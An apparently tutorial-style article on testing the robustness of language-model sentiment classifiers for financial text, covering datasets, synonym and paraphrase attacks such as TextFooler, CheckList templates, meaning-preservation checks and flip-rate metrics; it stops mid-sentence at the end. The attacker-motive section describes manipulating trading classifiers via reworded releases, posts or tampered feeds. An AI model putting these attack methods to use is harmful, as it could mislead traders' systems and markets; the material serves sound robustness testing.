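# Testing the Robustness of Language-Model Sentiment Classifiers for Financial Text

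## What financial sentiment classifiers do and what a robustness test asks

Financial sentiment analysis is the automatic labelling of financial text by tone. A sentiment classifier takes a headline, company filing, tweet or passage from an earnings call and returns a label (positive, negative or neutral) or a score on that scale. Bloomberg, Thomson Reuters and RavenPack sell such scores (Sinha, Kedas and colleagues, 2023, *SEntFiN 1.0*), and funds and researchers also build their own classifiers. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that turn a positive or negative headline directly into a decision to buy a stock or sell it short, and others that feed the score and prices into another model. The asset manager Quoniam recently added a language model to its news-sentiment strategy to score the forward-looking parts of news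 (Lipsky, 2026, *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM*).

A sentiment label can trigger a trade without anyone reading the text. Robustness testing checks whether the label stays the same when someone rewords the text, tampers with it, or scores it again with another instruction or model. In this field, "sensitivity analysis" means measuring how the output changes when the input does.

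### Polarity in financial text

A word's everyday polarity is a poor guide to the sentiment of a financial sentence. "The loss shrank to 0.3 million euros" contains the negative word "loss" but is good news for a shareholder. "Profit" is usually a positive word, and "Profit increased" is a positive sentence, but "Profit was 10 million" is neutral because the reader cannot tell whether 10 million is better or worse than before.

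Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, deal with this by sorting financial terms by whether an increase is good or bad. Profit is "positive-if-up" and liability is "negative-if-up", and most such terms are neutral until a verb indicates their direction. A classifier that responds to "loss" but ignores "shrank" will label the first sentence negative when it is positive.

### From text to label

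The simplest tool is a word list. The standard one in finance comes from *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) and is based on the vocabulary of 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with the securities regulator. The list has 2,337 words that usually mean bad news for a firm and 353 that usually mean good news. Earlier studies had used the general-purpose Harvard list, but 73.8% of its negative counts in 10-Ks came from words that are typically not negative in finance, such as tax, cost, capital and liability.

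The program looks up every word of the filing and divides the number of negative words by the total, which comes to 1.39% in the average 10-K. It accounts for negation only for positive words, and only when "not", "never" or one of four similar words is among the three words before. A refined version multiplies each word's frequency term by log(*N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of filings and *d* the number that contain the word. "Loss" occurs in more than 90% of filings, so its weight falls by more than 90%. In the University of Notre Dame's *10X Summaries*, the output for each filing is a row of numbers giving the total word count and the count in each of seven categories, including negative, positive, uncertain and litigious.

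Labeling a single sentence requires a further rule. Malo and colleagues called a sentence neutral if it contained no listed words, and positive or negative if at least two-thirds of its listed words pointed that way. With the Loughran-McDonald list, this rule found only 12.5% of the positive sentences and 16.2% of the negative ones, even among sentences on which all human annotators agreed. Short texts often contain no listed words. Terblanche and Marivate (2021), in *Loughran McDonald-SA-2020 Sentiment Word List*, tried the original lists on headlines about the South African company Sasol and found matches in only 37% of them. A word-list score depends only on the listed words, their negators and the text's length, so it is robust to any edit that leaves these unchanged, but replacing one listed word with an unlisted synonym always changes it.

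Finance-tuned models replace the count with a learned representation. *FinBERT* (Araci, 2019) starts with BERT, a language model that Google trained on books and Wikipedia. Araci trained it further on 46,143 Reuters documents and then on 3,101 labelled sentences. FinBERT first splits the input into word pieces, up to 64 of them in Araci's experiments, and puts a special marker in front. Twelve layers then recompute a list of numbers for each piece based on all the others. The last layer's 768 numbers for the marker serve as the representation, or embedding, of the whole sentence. Larger models use longer lists. *The Stock Market Doesn't Know How to Read the News* (Swedroe) describes a study in which E5-Mistral-7B turned each Reuters article into 4,096 numbers.

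One more layer turns the embedding into three class scores. Write *h* for the 768 numbers. Each label has its own 768 weights *w* and a constant *b*, all learned from the labelled sentences, and its score is

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

that is, each number times its weight, summed, plus the constant. To get probabilities the program raises *e* to each score and divides by the sum of the three results. Suppose a sentence scores 2.0 for positive, 1.6 for neutral and −1.0 for negative. The probabilities are then 58%, 39% and 3%, and the label is positive. An edit that lowers the positive score by a little over 0.4 and leaves the others alone makes the label neutral. Researchers call such a change of label a flip.

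Geometrically, the points where two labels score equally form a flat boundary in the 768-dimensional space. A sentence's margin is the distance from its embedding to that boundary, which equals the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between the two weight lists. Rewording a sentence moves its embedding slightly, and whether the label changes depends on the direction of the move and its size relative to the margin.

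*A Survey of Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (Nie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) lists three different models named FinBERT, from 2019, 2020 and 2021. Yang, Uy and Huang (2020), in *FinBERT*, trained theirs on a large body of financial communications, and results for Araci's FinBERT may not hold for that model.

FinGPT belongs to a later family of models that write their answers as text. *FinGPT* (2023) used LoRA, which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, in this case 3.67 million instead of 6.17 billion. The labels came from dividing the percentage change in the stock's price into three bands, so "positive" in that training data means that the price went up, even if a reader would not call the news good. A sentiment training set for FinGPT on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, pairs each news item or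 tweet with a question about its sentiment and a list of permitted answers. The model computes an embedding of this whole input, uses it to score every word piece in its vocabulary, and then writes one piece as the label.

Such tuning takes little computing time. *Instruct-FinGPT* (2023) tuned LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, in 58 minutes on eight graphics processors. *FinLoRA* (Wang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) measured an average gain of 36% over untuned models, but its 19 datasets include the analysis of structured company accounts, so the figure does not measure sentiment alone.

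A prompted model works like FinGPT but without the financial training. The user sends a general-purpose model the text and an instruction that defines the labels or requests a number instead. In a trading study summarised in Swedroe's *Can AI Read the News Better Than You?*, researchers asked a small version of ChatGPT to score from 0 to 1 whether the latest news supported a stock's continued rise, and used the score to choose and weight stocks.

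Because the instruction defines the labels, the same three labels can mean different things in two classifiers. Swedroe's *Sorting Gold from Gravel* (2026) reports a test in which Tommi Johnsen and Svetlana Shasharina ran FinBERT and Anthropic's Claude side by side on a live news feed. For FinBERT, "neutral" amounted to flat wording, while their instruction to Claude defined it as giving a portfolio manager no reason to act. Of the 106 articles that Claude labelled positive or negative, FinBERT labelled 44 neutral, including one with Cisco's 4,000 layoffs in the headline. A good part of this gap comes from the difference in definition. The 41.5% is also not an error rate for FinBERT, because the researchers adjusted the instruction until Claude matched their own judgement and then used Claude's labels as the standard.

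### The labelled datasets

Most robustness tests start from sentences that people have already labelled. The most common source is Financial PhraseBank, built by Malo and colleagues. *Natural language processing in finance* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the three benchmarks that most research on financial sentiment has settled on. It holds 4,840 English sentences (Araci counts 4,845) from news about companies listed in Helsinki. Sixteen annotators with a business background, thirteen of them master's students, labelled the sentences, with five to eight annotators for each. They judged, from an investor's point of view, whether each sentence might move the stock price up, down or not at all. They had to rely on the sentence alone, without outside knowledge of the company.

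Malo and colleagues published the collection in four nested versions, according to how many annotators agreed on the majority label.

| Agreement among annotators | Sentences | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,259 | 13.4% | 61.4% | 25.2% |
| more than 75% | 3,448 | 12.2% | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| more than 66% | 4,211 | 12.2% | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| more than 50% | 4,840 | 12.5% | 59.4% | 28.2% |

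On a subset of 150 sentences that all sixteen annotators labelled, pairs agreed 98.7% of the time when separating positive from negative, but only 75.2% when separating positive from neutral. According to Malo and colleagues, agreement was lower there because companies habitually describe themselves in glowing terms, and readers differ on how much of that is news. So if a paraphrase flips a disputed sentence from positive to neutral, the classifier may be doing no worse than a second annotator. A flip from positive to negative is much harder to excuse, because annotators rarely disagreed on that distinction.

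PhraseBank includes only sentences that contain at least one term from its financial lexicon, so it has more loaded vocabulary than ordinary news. Araci's FinBERT was also trained on PhraseBank. If a tester draws sentences from the whole collection to reword, about two-thirds of them will be sentences the model saw in training with their correct labels.

SEntFiN, from some of the same researchers, addresses a different weakness by labelling each company or other entity in a headline separately, since the same headline can be good for one company and bad for another. It contains 10,753 headlines from the Indian newspaper *The Economic Times*, averaging about ten words, with 14,404 labels in total. In 1,233 headlines the labels conflict. Three business students, told to think like investors, labelled everything independently, and the organiser had to settle less than 2% of cases. The students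 again had difficulty separating positive from neutral, with 80.36% agreement. To show a model which company to judge, Sinha and colleagues replace its name with "Target" and all other names with "Other". No single label is correct for a headline with conflicting labels, so anyone testing a classifier that returns one label per sentence should leave those headlines out or test each company separately.

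The third dataset, Twitter Financial News Sentiment, contains 11,932 finance-related tweets labelled bearish (expecting a fall), bullish (expecting a rise) or neutral (expecting neither), according to zeroshot in *twitter-financial-news-sentiment*. When waang asked about the labelling in *Need more information about this dataset*, the creator replied that one person had done it all. There is therefore no agreement rate to help separate borderline tweets from clear ones, which makes flips on this dataset harder to interpret than flips on the full-agreement part of PhraseBank.

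### Accuracy and robustness

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a held-out test set. They set aside some labelled sentences, train on the rest, and count how many of the set-aside sentences the classifier labels correctly. Araci did this ten times, setting aside a different tenth each time. FinBERT labelled 86% of PhraseBank sentences correctly, and 97% of those on which all annotators agreed. BERT, trained on the same labelled sentences but without the extra Reuters text, reached 85% and 96%, so the Reuters text added little to accuracy.

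This kind of accuracy measures how often a classifier correctly labels sentences as originally written. A classifier is robust if its label stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, such as when "rose" is replaced with "climbed". Neither property implies the other. A program that labels every sentence "neutral" never changes its label, but it would be right only 59.4% of the time on PhraseBank.

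For this reason testers use two kinds of check. In an invariance test the input changes and the label should stay: "profit rose by a tenth" becomes "profit was up 10%". In a directional test the label or score should move in a known direction, as when "rose" becomes "fell". The second kind catches errors that the first lets through. One of Araci's examples is a company whose pre-tax loss came to 0.3 million euros after 2.2 million in an earlier quarter. The right label is positive and FinBERT answered negative; Araci calls the failure to work out which figure is higher the most common type of error. If FinBERT gave the same wrong answer to twenty rewordings of that sentence, it would pass every invariance test. Exchanging the two figures turns good news into bad, and a classifier that answers "negative" both times fails. (How to count such failures is a matter of metrics, which need care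 of their own.)

Even if a classifier passes both kinds of test, its label may not be a good forecast. Zhang and Zhang point out that a report of unexpectedly strong hiring can lift the market in one economic climate and depress it in another where investors fear higher interest rates. A robustness test holds the climate fixed and changes only the text, the instruction or the model.

### Accidental and deliberate changes

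Writers often vary their wording without trying to influence a classifier. In the Indian headlines, "stock" also appears as "stk" and "shares", and the engineering company Larsen & Toubro as "L&T" or "Larsen". To test the effect of this variation, a tester collects variants that writers really use and reports how often the label changes. Someone who wants a particular label instead tries many variants and keeps the one that produces it. The first procedure estimates average performance and the second searches for the worst case, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

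A company has a motive to make classifiers label its results as good news. A trader who already holds the stock gains if a falsely positive label leads other people's systems to buy, and a short seller gains if a falsely negative one leads them to sell. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald worried that managers would avoid the words on a short list if they knew those words drove returns, so they made their list long. But anyone can download the current version, the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists*.

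The text such a person can change depends on their position. A company can choose the wording of its press releases and filings, but it can't change the facts in them without committing fraud. A trader can write posts. Someone who breaks into a news feed can change other people's headlines, even by a single character.

The attacker's knowledge of the target model matters as much. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how strongly each word affects each class score, which shows where to edit first. Anyone has this access to FinBERT, since its weights are on Hugging Face, and the word list can be read in full. With black-box access, the attacker can only send in texts and see the output. Most attempts reveal very little if the output is only a label, but if it includes scores, the attacker can see a label's score fall before the label changes. Commercial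 prompted models are usually black boxes. An outsider cannot even send trial texts to a fund's private system, so they would have to practise on a substitute such as FinBERT and hope that wording which changes one model's label also changes the other's.

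## Making test sentences that keep the original meaning

An invariance test rewords a sentence without changing its correct label. If an edit turns "profit rose" into "profit fell", the classifier should switch from positive to negative, and counting that switch as a failure makes the classifier look worse than it is. Programs can generate thousands of test sentences, but they often change the meaning by accident, so much of the work is checking their output.

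### Typing noise

The simplest programs edit characters. They replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, insert a stray symbol, or imitate a scanner's mistakes by turning "stock" into "st0ck". Readers can usually correct such errors, so the right label stays the same. Edits that use look-alike letters or hidden text are invisible to readers. But the classifier receives different word pieces. Balakrishnan, Fang and Zhu show in *Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data* (2022) that BERT keeps "stock" as one piece but splits "st0ck" into "s", "t", "0" and "ck". Some programs also delete words at random, which is less safe because "sales decreased by 10%" has no clear label without its verb.

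Balakrishnan and colleagues applied such noise to Financial PhraseBank to test whether prefix tuning works as well as ordinary fine-tuning on noisy text. Fine-tuning updates all 108 million weights of BERT-base, while prefix tuning freezes them and trains about 371,000 added ones. The researchers split the 4,840 sentences into 3,388 for training, 726 for validation and 726 for testing, and corrupted between 10% and 50% of the words in each training and validation sentence. They left the test sentences clean, reasoning that a company can clean a small test set by hand but not a large training set. The experiment therefore measures how well a model learns from noisy text, not how often a trained classifier changes its label when a headline contains a typing error.

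The table gives BERT-base's mean F1 over five runs at the 50% level. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of that label's sentences that the model finds.

| Corruption of the training text | Prefix tuning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48 | 85.48 |
| Keyboard errors | 80.57 | 82.00 |
| Inserted characters | 80.84 | 81.97 |
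| Deleted words | 81.98 | 82.50 |
| Scanner errors | 75.77 | 77.49 |
| Antonyms (every word that has one) | 64.05 | 62.23 |

Fine-tuning did a little better than prefix tuning under every kind of real noise, and its results varied less from run to run under keyboard and scanner errors. RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, showed a similar pattern in single runs, where keyboard errors at the 50% level lowered its F1 by 9.04 points with prefix tuning and 4.80 with fine-tuning. The single-run figures need some caution because the table lists the same BERT prefix-tuning results for inserted characters as for deleted words at both the 40% and 50% levels, which looks like a copying error.

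The antonym row does not belong with the others because swapping in antonyms can reverse a sentence's meaning. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' example, sales that "decreased by 10%" become sales that "increase by 10%", but the sentence keeps its old label. A model trained on such sentences learns to label good news as negative and then fails on clean text. Fine-tuning lost more performance here because it adapts more closely to its training data. If a tester made the same swaps in a test set and kept the old labels, a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on almost every altered sentence.

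### Synonym substitution

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), replaces whole words. It needs only black-box access to the classifier, including its output scores.

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the right label falls, which ranks the words by influence. It then sets aside function words such as "the".
2. For the most influential word it collects up to 50 candidates whose embeddings lie close to that word's, and keeps those with the same part of speech.
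3. It tries each candidate in the sentence and discards any that moves the embedding of the whole sentence too far.
4. If a remaining candidate changes the label, it chooses the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

On short movie reviews, these word swaps cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about 17% of the words. Jin and colleagues also had people label 100 altered reviews, made to fool an older type of network, and 92% of the labels matched those of the originals. They acknowledged some bad swaps, such as replacing "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money.

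Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) were more critical of TextFooler in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They asked people whether its changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average answer was 3.28. One attack counted as successful because BERT's label changed from positive to negative after "riveting" was replaced with "baffling" in a film review. Morris and colleagues then raised the minimum similarity between words to 0.9 and between sentences to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. With these limits, people agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning, but the attack's success rate on movie reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Stricter limits also reject some acceptable edits, so removing bad edits doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, a success rate for synonym attacks means little unless it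 is reported with the limits used.

Some synonym swaps change a sentence's meaning because many words have several senses. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that a large fraction of the replacements made by four widely used methods were invalid, and pointed out that programs using the WordNet dictionary ignore which sense a word has in the sentence. Financial text contains many words that can cause this error. For example, a program might replace the "interest" that a borrower pays with "curiosity".

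Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) have since run synonym tests on larger models in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, using white-box access and general text. On the review sentences of the SST-2 dataset, Llama-7B's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 82.0%, and T5-11B's from 96.6% to 22.5%. Their method filters candidate words by comparing each one with the word it replaces, which only weakly guarantees that the whole sentence keeps its meaning.

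### Paraphrases and templates

A prompted model can rewrite the whole sentence, changing its grammar and word order as well as its vocabulary. The result usually reads better than a chain of synonym swaps, but the model may drop a figure or add a claim. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used a paraphrase attack by Can Türetken and Leippold to generate up to 40 rewordings of each PhraseBank sentence. They discarded near-duplicates and any rewordings that a reference model placed too far from the original, leaving a median of 35 per sentence.

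Templates avoid the problem by building sentences whose right label the tester already knows. The standard method is CheckList, from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*. The tester draws a grid with one row for each ability the task needs, such as vocabulary, negation or tolerance of typing errors, and one column for each of three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels that all probe one ability. "The food is not poor" should come out positive or neutral.
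- An invariance test might add a typing error. (Swapping people's names is another common edit, which *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (2026) applies to personal attributes in general.)
- A directional test might add "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline, after which the sentiment should not become more positive.

Only the minimum functionality test needs labels. The other two compare the classifier's outputs before and after the edit, so a tester can run them on unlabelled news.

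To fill the grid, the tester writes a pattern with slots and lets a program combine the entries. One pattern might be "[Company]'s [item] [verb] to [new figure] from [old figure]". Ten companies, four items, six verbs and five pairs of figures give 1,200 sentences. The label depends on whether a rise in the item is good or bad news. The program must choose figures that suit the verb, or it will write that profit "fell to 12 million from 10 million".

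Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, mainly on airline text. Swapping two adjacent letters changed 5.6% to 10.4% of predictions. The services failed on 90.4% to 100% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". These sentences were chosen to be hard, so the rates do not estimate how often the services failed on ordinary text, and the services may have changed in the seven years since. The results still show why a grid is useful, because one overall accuracy figure would have hidden the difference between handling typos and handling negation.

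### Similarity under a reference model

The usual automatic check embeds the original and the variant with a reference model and measures the distance between them. The tester sets a similarity budget η and rejects any variant that lies farther away. Some researchers report a distance and others a cosine, but if the embeddings have length 1, each converts into the other. Write *a* for the original's embedding and *b* for the variant's. The squared distance is

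|*a* − *b*|² = |*a*|² + |*b*|² − 2(*a* · *b*) = 2 − 2(*a* · *b*).

For vectors of length 1, *a* · *b* is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is therefore at most η exactly when 2 − 2 cos θ ≤ η², which rearranges to

cos θ ≥ 1 − η²/2.

A budget of η = 0.5 gives 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875, an angle of about 29 degrees.

Morris and colleagues chose a sentence threshold of 0.98, which the same conversion turns into η = 0.2. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, using a small reference model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, found no paraphrase closer than about η = 0.25, a cosine of 0.97, so a threshold of 0.98 would have rejected all their paraphrases, good and bad. A threshold that suits one method can be useless for another because the two teams used different reference models and because swapping a few words moves a sentence less than rewriting it.

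A sentence with a reversed meaning can pass even a strict similarity threshold. Reference models learn to place texts on the same subject close together, and a sentence about rising profit has the same subject as one about falling profit. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 also averages the vectors of all the word pieces, so one changed word among twenty contributes little to the average, although it also changes the vectors of the pieces around it.

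Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 of them a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, and two answers that differed only in the figure, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 50.6% on the basic version with whole numbers. Some larger models did better on particular formats, up to 74.2% for NV-Embed-v2 on numbers such as 0.8. The task compares a question with answers rather than a sentence with its paraphrase, but a model that cannot tell 20% from 5% there is a poor way to check whether a paraphrase has changed a figure.

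### A second model's verdict

A tester can instead check whether the two sentences mean the same thing by using a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. If the paraphrase is sound, each sentence follows from the other. If the variant has lost some information, it follows from the original, but the original doesn't follow from it. Cosine similarity can't distinguish these cases because it is the same in both directions. The tester can also label the variant with another sentiment classifier and reject the variant if the label has changed.

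Either way, the judge adds its own errors. In *Can News Predict the Market?*, Karaoglu and Gowda (2026) used a RoBERTa inference model to label PhraseBank sentences by whether each implied something bullish, bearish or neutral. On sentences where all annotators agreed, the model was right only 67.3% of the time, while FinGPT was right 98.7% of the time.

Judge models can also miss the edits they are meant to catch. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa models that decide whether two questions are duplicates, both about 91% accurate on the usual test set. The models failed in 97.4% and 100% of cases on pairs like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?". A judge with that weakness would accept "the bank sued the fund" as a paraphrase of "the bank was sued by the fund". Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler's word swaps cut the accuracy of a BERT inference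 model from 89.4% to 4.0%, so an edit that causes errors in the target model may also cause errors in the judge. These are small models from 2019 and 2020, but testers who use a current model should still measure its error rate on a sample of pairs that people have checked.

### Figures, dates and comparisons

Since embeddings handle numbers badly, a separate rule should compare the numbers in the two sentences. A program extracts every figure from both sentences, along with its unit, its period and what it measures, and rejects the variant if any figure is missing, new or attached to something else. These details are needed because "rose to 12 from 10" and "fell to 10 from 12" contain the same numbers. The rule also has to accept equivalent forms, such as "10%" and "a tenth".

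*FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasting, separates rewordings from numerical changes. Its numerical variants alter decimal precision, units or inessential values, and the scoring accepts equivalent units. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each run in two research systems, changed 16.8% to 23.7% of their forecasts after a rewording and 7.0% to 9.2% after a numerical change. These are forecasts rather than sentiment labels, but here too a single pooled rate would have hidden the difference.

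### Human judgement

Human judgment remains the standard for the other checks, but people's answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because readers may say yes to sentences that share most of their words but mean different things. They instead ask whether the changes preserve the meaning, and require an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), raters generally disagreed that replacement words kept the original meaning, whether or not they saw the context.

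For a sentiment test, asking annotators to label the sentiment is more direct. *Double Perturbation* (2021) did this for 100 successful attacks. Annotators gave the same label before and after a synonym swap in 85% of cases for swaps in the original text, but only 71% for swaps in the altered text on which the classifier had proved vulnerable. People's labels are therefore also more likely to change in the cases that look like classifier failures. Some of the remaining 29% will be ordinary inconsistency, since people do not always give the same sentence the same label twice. In a financial test, annotators should read each variant without seeing the original, and should judge it as investors would, as the PhraseBank annotators did.

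### One earnings sentence and four variants

Suppose the target model correctly labels this sentence as positive: "Operating profit rose to EUR 12.4 million in the third quarter from EUR 9.8 million a year earlier."

| Variant | What has changed | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| "Third-quarter operating profit was EUR 12.4 million, up from EUR 9.8 million in the same period last year." | Wording only | Positive |
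| "Operating profit was EUR 12.4 million in the third quarter." | The earlier figure is gone | Neutral |
| "Operating profit fell to EUR 9.8 million in the third quarter from EUR 12.4 million a year earlier." | The direction is reversed | Negative |
| "Third-quarter operating profit was EUR 12.4 million, a change of EUR 2.6 million from a year earlier." | The direction is unclear | Disputed |

A flip on the reworded sentence is a failure, because a reader learns exactly what the original told them.

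The shortened sentence does not belong in an invariance test, because removing the earlier figure changes the correct label from positive to neutral. The sentence is still true, but it now only states a profit, which Malo and colleagues treat as neutral. A classifier that still labels it positive has made a mistake, which the tester can record in a minimum functionality test with "neutral" as the expected label.

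The reversed sentence is a good directional test, which the classifier fails if it still labels the sentence positive. A careless check is also most likely to miss this variant, because it has the same subject, the same two figures and nearly the same words as the original.

The tester should not count any answer to the sentence about "a change of EUR 2.6 million" as a failure, because profit may have risen from 9.8 million or fallen from 15.0 million, and a reader who has not seen the original cannot know which. The tester should drop the sentence, or keep it in a separate group to see how the classifier handles unclear text.

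### When annotators disagree about the original

Some sentences have no clear label even before anyone edits them. One PhraseBank sentence says that a long-standing partnership will give ESL Shipping the opportunity to update its fleet and improve its efficiency. Malo and colleagues note that an annotator might read this as good news or as routine corporate self-praise. On the subset that all sixteen annotators labelled, pairs of annotators chose the same label 74.9% of the time on average, which limits how much agreement with the published labels a tester can demand. The figure is a weaker guide to how consistent a single classifier should be with itself, because two people can judge the same words differently.

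Karaoglu and Gowda's results show how much the choice of sentences matters. The table's last column is calculated from their accuracy figures and covers the 2,582 sentences on which the annotators did not all agree.

| Model | All sentences | More than 75% agreement | Full agreement | At least one dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT | 92.0% | 96.8% | 98.7% | 86% |
| FinBERT | 89.0% | 94.7% | 97.2% | 82% |
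| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4% | 87.9% | 92.1% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.4% | 88.0% | 92.0% | 70% |

By the same calculation, almost nine in ten of FinBERT's errors are on sentences the annotators disagreed about. Some of these errors are real mistakes, but for others the majority label is debatable.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari avoid the problem by using only full-agreement sentences. They drew 200 and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly, so any flip on a sound paraphrase departs from a label all the annotators agreed on. However, full-agreement sentences are the easy cases and make up less than half of PhraseBank, so a classifier that labels them consistently may still flip on ordinary news. A tester can also include harder sentences and report flips separately for each level of agreement. But the agreement level applies only to the original, and a paraphrase of a full-agreement sentence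 can still be ambiguous.

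## Measuring robustness through flips, accuracy and agreement

A tester with a set of sound rewordings runs the classifier on both versions of each sentence and counts the labels that changed. The running example below uses invented counts for 100 sentences, each with one rewording, and a classifier that labels 90 of the originals correctly.

| Original | Reworded version | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
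| Right | Right | 63 |
| Right | Wrong | 27 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different label | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same label | 5 |

### Flip rate, attack success rate and accuracy under attack

The flip rate is the share of all texts whose label changes:

flip rate = (27 + 3 + 2) / 100 = 32%.

The flip rate can be calculated without correct labels, so a fund can measure it on its own unlabelled news. Because it ignores correctness, it	counts the three sentences whose predictions changed from wrong to right as failures, along with the 27 that changed from right to wrong.

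The attack success rate covers only the sentences that the classifier first labelled correctly, and gives the share that became wrong:

attack success rate = 27 / 90 = 30%.

Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts with the right label after the rewriting:

accuracy under attack = (63 + 3) / 100 = 66%.

Published figures with these names often follow other formulas. TextAttack, an open-source library for attacking text classifiers, skips any text that the classifier already gets wrong. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a run on 200 film reviews. The classifier got 43 wrong, and the attack succeeded on 128 of the other 157, for a success rate of 81.5% and an accuracy under attack of 29/200, or 14.5%. In the running example, this rule would skip the ten sentences that the classifier got wrong, so the three corrections would not happen and accuracy under attack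 would be 63%. The glossary of heart-library, another testing toolkit, defines one accuracy over all samples and another over only those the classifier got right before the attack, which here would be 66% and 70%.

The definition of attack success rate also varies. OpenAttack's code divides successes by all attacked texts, which gives 27% if the tester submits all 100 sentences and counts the 27 spoiled ones as successes. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses the term for the fall in accuracy, here 90 − 66 = 24 points. One experiment can therefore have a "success rate" of 24%, 27% or 30%, and a reader needs the five counts to convert between them.

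The fall in accuracy is also a net figure, so if a rewording spoils as many labels as it corrects, accuracy stays the same however many labels flip. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured this on factual and mathematical questions. They graded each model's answer to the original question and compared that grade with the most common one across all wordings. For Qwen-3 1.7B on the TruthfulQA benchmark, accuracy did not change, yet the grade differed on 23% of questions. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, accuracy changed by 0.1 points and the grade differed on 14%. These tasks are not sentiment classification, but comparing accuracy before and after rewording hides offsetting changes in sentiment classification in the same way.

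### Sampling error

Another 100 sentences from the same source would probably give a somewhat different flip rate. With *p* for the measured rate and *n* for the number of sentences, the usual 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.32 ± 1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68/100) = 0.32 ± 0.09,

or 23% to 41%. Halving its width takes four times as many sentences. For a sense of scale, tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, gives flip rates of 30% for FinBERT and 22% for FinGPT on Financial PhraseBank. With separate samples, it would take about 230 sentences per model before the interval for a gap of that size excluded zero.

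The formula fails when flips are rare. If a test of 100 sentences produces no flips, the formula gives an interval of 0 ± 0, even though a classifier with a true flip rate of 3% would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

It also assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester writes 25 rewordings of each of 100 sentences, the 2,500 results are not independent, because a sentence that flips under one rewording is likely to flip under another. A bootstrap accounts for this by drawing 100 sentences at random with replacement, keeping each one's rewordings together, and recalculating the flip rate. After this is repeated 1,000 times, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, used 1,000 resamples for a benchmark of reworded questions about chest X-rays. To compare two models on the same questions, they recorded which models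 flipped on each question and shuffled the model names 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Flip rates are harder to measure for prompted models because some answers contain no usable label. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded answers such as "possibly", which made up 12% of the answers from one model, RadFM, on one dataset. Suppose 8 of 100 reworded sentences get an unreadable answer and 25 of the other 92 flip. The flip rate is 27% among the readable answers, but could be anywhere from 25% to 33% for all 100.

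### The table of label transitions

A single flip rate does not show which label became which. A transition table does, with the original labels in the rows and the new ones in the columns. Suppose that 60 of the 100 sentences are really neutral, 28 positive and 12 negative, close to the mix in PhraseBank. One table that fits the earlier counts is this:

| Original label | Now negative | Now neutral | Now positive | Total |
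|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Neutral | 2 | 47 | 10 | 59 |
| Positive | 3 | 12 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 11 | 62 | 27 | 100 |

The 68 sentences on the diagonal keep their label. Of the 32 flips, 27 are between neutral and another label, and five are between positive and negative. The totals barely change, and with the labels coded −1, 0 and 1, average sentiment falls only from 0.19 to 0.16. A fund that averages a day's news would therefore hardly notice a change, but one that trades on single headlines would make different decisions on almost a third of them.

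The table does not show whether a flip corrected an error or introduced one. Of the ten sentences that flipped from neutral to positive, eight went from correctly to incorrectly classified, one went the other way, and one was misclassified both times. A tester who has the correct labels can separate these cases by printing one table for each correct label.

Mean absolute error (MAE) condenses the table into one number that gives more weight to longer jumps. On the same coding, it is the average distance between the old label and the new one:

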